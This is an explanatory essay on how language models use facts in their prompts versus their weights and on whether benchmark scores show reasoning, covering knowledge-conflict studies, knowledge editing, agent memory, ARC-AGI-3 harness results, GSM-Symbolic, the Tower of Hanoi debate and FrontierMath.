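An attribution graph shows more of the connections. The edge from "Texas" to "Austin" is the nearest equivalent to one of MYCIN's rules, but it describes an influence in one prompt, not a general rule about capitals. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. That is practical for a specialist investigating one important answer, but not for a user who wants to check every answer from a chatbot.

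Researchers have tried these tools on only a few models. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that introduced attribution graphs, demonstrates them on an 18-layer language model, and the Dallas case comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main workspace experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, with some on Opus 4.6. Anthropic built these models and also did the research, which makes Nanda's replication on Qwen especially useful. It covers the core claims, but he is less convinced by some of the finer details about the workspace.

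For the best-studied answers, such as "Sacramento" and "6", a person can name an intermediate conclusion, change it and see the answer change accordingly. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a plausible explanation alone. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no dangerous reasoning with their method would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because they could easily have missed the part of the computation that mattered.

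## How does a language model use new facts and experience?

A language model's weights do not normally change while it answers a question, so it can get new facts about the question only from the text in its prompt. That text may contradict what the model has stored in its weights. The model also starts every conversation with the same weights, so it keeps nothing from the previous conversation unless someone saves that conversation as text or trains the model on it.

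### How a document enters the computation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what time a museum closes. The software around the model searches the web, copies a passage into the prompt next to the question, and runs the model on the whole prompt. A transformer has no separate input for evidence, so the passage goes through the same layers as the question. Only the wording of the prompt and a few marker tokens indicate which words are the user's and which come from a web page.

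If the model has also stored a different closing time, its layers may retrieve that time while attention brings the time in the passage to the position where the model will answer. Both times then affect the vector from which the model calculates a score for each possible next token. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites work by Jin and colleagues on attention heads, the separate units that copy information within a layer. Some heads specialise in stored knowledge and others in the context, and Jin's team proposed resolving conflicts by disabling or altering particular heads.

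### How far should a contrary document change the answer?

Neither the model's stored answer nor the text it reads should always take precedence. Suppose the museum closes at either five or six, and the model's stored answer, six, has a 90% chance of being right. The model then reads a web page that gives the closing time as five, and pages of that kind are right 80% of the time.

The odds in favour of six were 9 to 1. If the museum does close at six, the chance that the page would give five is 0.2, and if it closes at five, the chance is 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are:

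(9 / 1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 9 / 4

The probability of six is therefore 9/13, or about 0.69. The model should still answer "six", but with much less confidence. If the page were right 95% of the time, the probability of six would fall to 0.32 and the model should switch to five. Two independent pages that are each right 80% of the time would reduce it to 0.36, which would also justify switching.

Applying this standard requires an estimate of how firmly the model holds its stored answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, uses semantic entropy. Researchers ask a model the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate:

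H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. H is 0 if the answers all agree, about 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly between two groups. The keynote paper uses H to detect conflicts within a model's stored knowledge, which can arise when training texts disagree because a fact is disputed or has changed. A model with a low H is consistent but not necessarily correct, since it could give the same wrong answer every time.

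### Experiments with altered passages

Early experiments suggested that models relied too much on stored facts. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type, such as a different city in a passage about someone's birthplace. Models often gave the original answer anyway, particularly when the names were familiar.

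Later experiments found that models deferred more to what they read. Sun, Bai and Dredze describe a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues in which models often changed their answers after reading convincing evidence. Kortukov and colleagues used realistic documents in 2024 and found that models updated their answers more reliably than the artificial tests had suggested. But if the model's original wrong answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing, the model was more likely to stick to it.

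*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a passage in which the researchers had changed the answer by a small or a large amount. Models replaced a correct answer with the passage's wrong one more than 60% of the time. As Bayes' rule requires, they did so less often when the altered answer was far from the truth, or when they had given their own first answer a high probability.

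The 60% figure alone does not prove that the models deferred too much. Passages that a search engine finds are usually right, and a model that treats them as 95% reliable should abandon an answer it considers 90% likely when a passage contradicts it. This policy will look bad in a test where every contradicting passage is false. A fairer test would mix true and false passages in known proportions, tell the model the proportions, and compare its confidence with the result of Bayes' rule.

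### When models defer too much or too little

Sun, Bai and Dredze argue that the right amount of deference depends on the task, so they tested the same facts in several tasks. They started with questions that have at least two acceptable answers and looked for the one each model already favoured. They counted an answer as the model's own only if the model chose it under every rewording of the question and rejected the alternatives.

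Each model then received a passage that supported its answer, made a plausible case for a different answer, or made an implausible case for a different answer. For example, a model might answer that a boulder from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contrary passage would attribute the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one would attribute them to a dance party.

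The largest model in the study was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. When the researchers told it to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible one, and 33.7% with a plausible contrary one. So GPT-5.2 relied far too much on plausible text it had been told to ignore. But the passages were not necessarily false, because they came from datasets in which both answers were acceptable. In ordinary use, a model that changed its answer after reading one might be behaving sensibly.

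Models made the opposite mistake, deferring too little to the passage, when the researchers told them to answer only from it. The user wanted to know what the passage stated, not whether it was true, but GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with a supporting one, the widest gap of the six models. Conflict between the passage and a model's own knowledge made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence.

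Asking models for a rationale, or repeating the passage, made them rely more on the passage. This helped on tasks that required using the passage and hurt on tasks that required using their own knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze also warn that when a model grades other models' answers, its stored knowledge can bias its marks if the reference passage contradicts that knowledge.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

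Stored knowledge can also interfere when a question is purely about logic. Consider two arguments:

- All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales can walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. The second has a true conclusion but is invalid, since grass needs water too. Someone who calls the first invalid and the second valid because of their conclusions shows belief bias.

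People often do this. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. Participants were therefore right about 90% of the time when logic and belief agreed and about 43% of the time when they conflicted.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the same gap in 14 language models. Twelve were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap at 46.9 points, about the same as the gap for people in the 1983 experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different arguments.

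Training a model to write a long chain of thought does not reliably remove the bias. Qwen3-Next 80B A3B Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 86.3% when logic and belief agreed and 58.3% when they conflicted. Two other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, had gaps of only 1.4 and 0.8 points. But both scored above 98% on each type of argument, which left almost no room for a gap, so one might still appear on harder arguments.

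### Editing a fact in the weights

A developer could try to prevent conflicts by correcting the stored fact. Meng and colleagues showed that this is possible for a single statement when they made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the edited model should also place the tower in Italy and give the Tiber as the nearest large river, while still giving the same height for the tower and placing the Louvre in Paris.

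In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects. Their test, RippleEdits, showed that the main editing methods often failed to carry an edit through to related facts. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models did worst on questions that combine the edited fact with another fact, and did even worse as the number of steps increased.

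In 2023, Zhong and colleagues measured the problem with a test called MQuAKE. Before any edits, the language model GPT-J answered more than 40% of the multi-step questions correctly. After the researchers edited it with Meng's method, it gave the new answer to about 90% of questions about the edited facts, but correctly answered fewer than 10% of the multi-step questions that depended on them, a failure that a user would miss by checking only the edited facts.

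The failure probably comes from how a model stores facts. The association between the Eiffel Tower and France may have its own place in the weights, so an edit that replaces Paris with Rome might leave it unchanged. A program that works out the country from the city each time would not have this problem, but one that had saved "France" as a conclusion could. In the 1970s, researchers developed truth maintenance systems to address this. These systems recorded the premises behind each conclusion so that a program could withdraw the conclusion when a premise changed, but a language model's weights contain no such record.

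Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) calls this kind of damage a "ripple effect" and says the goal is to eliminate it, whereas Cohen and colleagues use the phrase for changes that should happen.

On RippleEdits, the best results came from simply putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. *RIPPLECOT* develops this approach by adding chains of thought to the examples in the prompt. The model can then combine the new fact with what it has stored, but only while the fact stays in the prompt.

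### Learning from attempts

The same trade-off applies to learning from experience. A model can learn from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, if the prompt contains three customer complaints that a garage has sorted by urgency, the model can sort a fourth in the same way. This learning disappears when the conversation ends or the software drops the examples to save space. Anyone can read the examples, but they may fit several rules, and the prompt does not show which one the model learned.

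The effects of reinforcement learning last much longer because it changes the weights. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program scores them. If one attempt out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above average, so training makes its tokens more likely. The other three are 0.25 below average, so training makes their tokens less likely. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any worked solutions to imitate.

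Training on those attempts does not produce a readable list of what the model learned. Developers can compare the model's behaviour before and after training, or look for changes with tools such as attribution graphs.

Written memory is easier to read. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, for example on a website. Its memory works as follows:

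1. The agent attempts a task, and the software records what it did.
2. The same model judges whether the attempt succeeded. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), which reproduces the prompts, explains that the model sees only the task and the record of its actions, not the real score.
3. The model writes down general lessons from the attempt, with different instructions for successes and failures.
4. When a new task arrives, the software finds relevant lessons and adds them to the prompt.

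Earlier systems such as Synapse and AWM saved lessons only from successes. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, a test on simulated websites, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with ReasoningBank lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when it also had lessons from failures. The difference is about six of the 187 tasks, which could easily be chance. *ReasoningBank* also reports that lessons developed over time, from simple procedures such as finding the navigation links to checks the agent adapted to the situation.

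The second step is a weak point because a model that mistakes a failure for a success may save the failed method and reuse it. However, *ReasoningBank* reports that the system tolerates errors by its judge. *Memory as Belief* (2026) describes a later system that avoids the problem where it can by showing the model several attempts at one question, with authoritative labels for success and failure. The system instructs the model to write rules that would help with similar problems, without names or numbers from the original. If every attempt failed, the model can record only a warning or a check, not a positive answer.

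These memories last as long as someone keeps the file, and a person can correct or delete a bad one. Another model can use them too. But a readable lesson in the prompt may have no effect on what the agent does.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a collection of games that test whether a system can learn from experience within a single task. The games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets them will struggle.

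The foundation had ten people try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. It scores each level that a system completes by comparing the number of actions the system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores 1% for that level. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. People don't usually score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

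When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on games that developers had not seen. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and blamed much of its low score on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes on its moves. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces old text with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and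 it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol scored 85.1% on the same 25 games with a harness that gave it written memory and let it build a model of each game in code. This score is harder to interpret because designers can tailor a harness to games they have seen. In the foundation's tests, a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

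In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two setups, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to retain the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations. The foundation also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

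| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's performance depends heavily on keeping what it has worked out from one move to the next. The weights are the same in both columns, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% does not come from better stored knowledge. With its earlier reasoning available, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, 34 points more than at maximum effort with only its notes. The foundation changed both reasoning retention and compaction at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

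The two columns also measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including its own, that set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement in a few months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results for Sol by calling harnesses built for the benchmark off limits. He accepted general settings available to every API user, if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

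Astra's result was weaker in the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter, but it is more useful for inspecting what Astra learned. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)", which records where to click to shorten one mechanism and rotate another. A person who knows the game can decode this and check it against the screen. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but an outsider cannot read how it worked out the rules.

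Saved notes can also help in later games. The software company Agno lets agents replay the public games with lessons from their own earlier runs or from another model's. With its own lessons, Sol completed all 183 levels in each of two listed runs, using 7,891 and 7,189 actions. These results show that written lessons can carry over to later runs of the same games, but not that they would help in a game nobody had played before.

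Even the unseen games may be partly familiar to the newest models, because developers have known the format since March and could have trained models on similar puzzles. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

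*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people who described their thoughts while playing ARC-AGI-3, found that both people and models infer some rules before seeing them in action, by analogy with things they already know. It suggests that future benchmarks include mechanisms that contradict familiar ones. For example, if dropped objects rose in a game, knowledge of gravity would mislead the player, and the score would depend on how quickly the player came to rely on what happened on the screen.

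## Do correct answers show that a model has reasoned?

Suppose four pupils simplify 16/64, and all write 1/4. The first divides the top and bottom by 16. The second has seen the question before and remembers the answer. The third notices that the last five answers on the worksheet were all 1/4 and guesses that this one is too. The fourth crosses out the 6 in each number, which happens to leave 1/4. A teacher who marks only the answers will give all four full marks, although only the first reasoned well.

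Tests of language models have the same weakness, because a model may answer correctly by recalling an item, exploiting a shortcut that works on that test, or writing an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer. Nwadike and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning from memorisation and comprehension, call accuracy an underdetermined proxy for reasoning because several processes can produce the same score.

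The teacher can learn more by changing the fraction to 12/24, which equals 1/2. Crossing out the 2s gives 1/4, the same guess also gives 1/4, and the pupil who relied on memory has no answer to recall. Researchers have tested language models the same way, changing familiar questions to see which ones the models still answer correctly.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if a model has trained on its questions or on material very like them. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, has 7,473 training examples and 1,319 test questions. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two ways such a set can be contaminated. In task contamination, the model has trained on the training examples, so it has practised a type of question that is meant to be new to it. In dataset contamination, it has trained on the test questions or near copies of them.

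Dataset contamination is worse than task contamination because the model may repeat the answer. After task contamination, the model may still work out each problem, but its score no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar type of problem. Both can happen without anyone cheating, since popular tests are on the web and developers collect training text there. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination because most companies do not publish their training data.

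Scores can also be too low. Nwadike and colleagues describe audits that found ambiguous questions and incorrect answer keys in well-known tests, so a model can lose marks even when it reasons well. Correcting these errors sometimes changed which model scored higher.

### Language models as Markov chains

Højer doubts that better tests could show that language models reason, because he takes them to be Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In snakes and ladders, for example, the next square depends on the current square and the dice, not on how the counter got there.

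For a language model, the state is the text in its context window, the longest stretch of text it can take in at once. Højer calls the mapping from each state to the probabilities of the next token a Markov kernel, written κ. The number of states is finite because the vocabulary and the window are, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can fill a window of 1,000 tokens in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways. Nobody could write out a table with a row for each state, so the kernel is only implicit in the weights.

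Training adjusts the weights until κ approximates how often each token follows each context in the training text. Nothing in that objective requires a conclusion to follow from its premises. If a model treats two logically equivalent questions alike, Højer attributes this to a regularity in the data that may not hold for the next pair. He also cites Stechly and colleagues, who found that nonsensical chains of thought still improved performance on some tasks. He thinks researchers began to call the output "reasoning" because of its format. He would rather call the process "inference" in the statistician's sense, which is roughly prediction from data.

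### Two measures of consistency

Højer proposes two ways to measure how closely a model's output respects logic. One is its stability under rewording. Let x be a prompt, and let T be a set of changes t that preserve its logic, such as swapping the order of two premises. The model is approximately stable if, for every t in T:

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T

V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. After a rewording, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is:

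½ (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

So ε_T is at least 0.2 for any set of changes that includes this one. "Yes" is the model's most probable answer both times, so a test that recorded only that answer would miss the difference.

The other measure concerns what a rule entails. For every prompt x from which a rule r leads to a conclusion y, the model should satisfy:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r

Suppose we tell the model that if the lamp is on, someone is home, and that the lamp is on. We then ask whether someone is home. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.96, δ_r is at least 0.04.

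A model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly stable, so stability alone does not show reasoning. The entailment measure can penalize even a perfect reasoner when premises support more than one conclusion. "It is cold and wet" entails both "it is cold" and "it is wet", but the probabilities of two different continuations cannot add up to more than 1. At least one of them gets 0.5 or less, so δ_r cannot fall below 0.5. Experimenters can avoid this by asking about one conclusion at a time. They also have to group answers by meaning, or a model that begins with "Yes" after one wording of a question and "Correct" after another will look unstable.

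### Does the description settle the question?

A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms by fixed rules, is also a Markov chain when it runs on a computer with finite memory. Its state is the contents of that memory, and each state leads to the next with a probability of 1. Any other program with finite memory, including MYCIN, is a Markov chain for the same reason. If being a Markov chain ruled out reasoning, no computer could reason, and Højer's description would not distinguish language models from other programs.

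The strongest argument for Højer's side is that a language model comes with no guarantee that its steps are valid. A correctly written prover can take only the steps its rules allow, so its conclusions follow from its axioms even on problems its programmers never considered. A language model gives some probability to tokens that begin an invalid step, and nobody has proved a useful bound on ε_T or δ_r for a large model. Experiments cannot establish one, because they cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a model that is consistent on common material may be inconsistent where it had little training data. The missing guarantee matters most to people who must rely on a model's argument but cannot check it.

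The best reply is that reasoning does not require a guarantee. The 1983 experiment on belief bias showed that people have none either, and nobody concluded that they could not reason. The training objective also does not determine the method a model learns. A model that has learned to add will predict the text of unfamiliar sums better than one that has memorised a list of sums, so training on prediction can favour a general procedure. When researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered "Sacramento". They had changed an intermediate conclusion, which is there even if the model is a statistical process. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers rather than likely text, although it may reward them even when the steps are poor.

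The reply succeeds against the claim that language models cannot reason, but it doesn't show how often they do. That depends on how well they perform on unfamiliar material.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on tasks that keep their usual procedure but change one of their usual assumptions. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the same sum is 100. A model that has learned to add and carry should get both right, while one that has mostly stored ordinary sums should get only the first.

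The team designed 11 tasks of this kind. In one, the models had to run programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the first item of a list 1 instead of 0. In another, they judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. A model could fail such a task because it had misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added a simple check for each one. For base 9, for example, they asked which number follows 18, and the correct answer is 20.

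GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but all four models tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2) did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. Some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

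The models still performed above chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that were better at a familiar task were usually better at its altered version. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning and reciting on a continuum. A model can have a general method for addition and also recall some sums from memory.

Part of the gap may arise because the altered tasks are harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician who has to name the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step. Citing Lampinen, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may not have given the models enough room to work. They suggest that people could adapt if they had enough time, but they did not test any people. But some of the altered tasks may have appeared in the models' training data, in which case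 the gap understates the models' reliance on familiar material.

All four models date from the first half of 2023, before companies sold reasoning models. The experiment is good evidence that those models relied partly on familiarity, but it does not show how large the gap is in current models.

### New numbers in old questions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a smaller change. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 new questions, which needed the same steps as the originals. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

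| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. Their evidence from changing the names and numbers in questions is too weak to establish this. They claim that every model did worse after the changes, but their results show that o1-mini improved and GPT-4o hardly changed.

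The drops that did occur may be partly due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the scores on the new questions with an original score that they treated as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between about 72% and 88% on 100 questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) makes this kind of objection. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't accept those assumptions and think extensive testing would add little to their main point.

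Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and a better statistical method. Versions of one question tend to be easy or hard together, so the researchers gave every template its own difficulty. If p is the chance of a correct answer to a question from template j, their model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·v + uⱼ

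Here v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and uⱼ is the template's difficulty. A negative b means a language model does worse on the new versions. Długosz and colleagues found a significant change for only 8 of the 20 models.

They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. To account for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question and included the total in their equation. A question containing 20 and 300, for example, scores about 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8. With this total included, the effect of the new versions was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models.

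The remaining failures had different patterns. Phi-2 still failed when the researchers reworded the worked examples in its prompt, but not when it could write a program to do the calculations, which suggests it knew what to calculate but made arithmetic mistakes. Gemma 2B improved when the examples began by listing the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns.

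A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real but too small to detect with 100 templates. In the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, 21 of 25 models scored higher on the originals than on a typical set of new versions. These results aren't independent, because every model answered the same questions, and larger numbers in the new versions could have lowered all their scores together. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that a few small models from 2024 or earlier relied on having seen these questions or similar ones. Długosz and colleagues tested no recent models and none with 30 billion parameters or more.

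### Irrelevant details

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant detail to a question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the extra detail did not generally help.

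*GSM-Symbolic* interprets this as a habit of converting statements into operations without understanding them. A more charitable explanation is that people rarely mention a fact in a mathematics problem unless it matters, so a solver might reasonably assume that Oliver does not want the small kiwis.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation on newer models. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant details, so the post uses new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified the added details and judged only 117 of 945 to be truly irrelevant. For example, it accepted a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a question about buying fewer, but rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later turned out to be worth two. On the 117 questions whose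 details were judged irrelevant, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the fall, but the filter may have made the test too easy. A language model selected which details were clearly irrelevant, and it may have discarded the ones that mislead language models. The verdicts of the other judge, Opus 4.6, agreed only modestly with those of GPT-5.5, and one of the two kept 36% of the questions while the other kept 12%. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for some of Apple's examples. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off, though few people would think that last year's prices affect today's bill.

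### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, varied the size of a problem instead of its wording, using puzzles that can grow indefinitely under the same rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that do not write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's V3.

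On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models can solve larger puzzles before failing but face the same fundamental limits as ordinary models.

In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment had confused reasoning with writing out the answer. The reply, most of which Lawsen credits to Claude Opus, argues that the models reached their output length limits, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a solution's length is a poor guide to its difficulty.

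The Tower of Hanoi shows why a puzzle's length matters. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete the 10-disk puzzle without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³) and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. A model could therefore score zero even if it applies the right method and slips only occasionally, as a person might. The unsolvable puzzles are a clearer flaw in the test, because no reasoner could have passed them.

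Lawsen recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that solves the puzzle, so that a model could show that it understands the method without listing every move. But the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. A fairer test would accept a program for a puzzle with new rules. The collapse is still evidence about reliability, because a user who needs 1,023 correct moves can't use a list with a mistake in it, even if the model understands the method.

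### Which failures persist

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects studies of such failures and sorts them into three kinds. Fundamental failures come from the architecture or training and appear across many tasks. Limitations belong to one domain, such as physics. Robustness failures appear when a harmless change to a question changes the answer.

Several basic failures persist despite attempts to fix them. Models still have trouble reversing facts they learned in one direction and combining facts they can state separately. Even reasoning models count unreliably, partly because they receive tokens rather than individual letters. Models also multiply less accurately as the numbers grow, and one study found that they could be better at giving the first digit of a product than the last. With the school method, the last digit is much easier because it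 depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, which for 347 × 628 are 7 and 8. A model that does better on the first digit is probably not using that method.

Song and colleagues also report biases that depend on how information is presented, such as sensitivity to its order and to numbers that appear early in a prompt. Training or prompting can reduce such a bias in one setting, but the bias often returns in another. Models have improved more clearly on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. GPT-3 largely failed these tests, while o1-mini passes many standard ones, though small changes to the questions can still cause newer models to make mistakes.

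The survey is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are now. It collects failures, so it cannot give a rate, and most of its evidence comes from models released between 2022 and 2025. Song and colleagues call for a permanent set of known failures that researchers would use to test every new model. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a reported weakness persists or nobody has retested for it.

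### Unpublished and unsolved problems

Models now do much better on the hardest tests. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch's June 2026 update had dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

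A model cannot recall an answer it has never seen, so using unpublished problems rules out the simplest alternative to reasoning. Astra's score is therefore much better evidence of reasoning than a similar score on GSM8K, but other explanations remain possible. Leaving problems unpublished prevents recall only if developers cannot see them either, and Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI, which had funded FrontierMath, had access to a large share of the original problems and solutions, with an agreement not to train on them. A model may also have been trained on similar problems. And because only the final answer is marked, a model could work out a few small cases and extend the pattern without proving that it holds.

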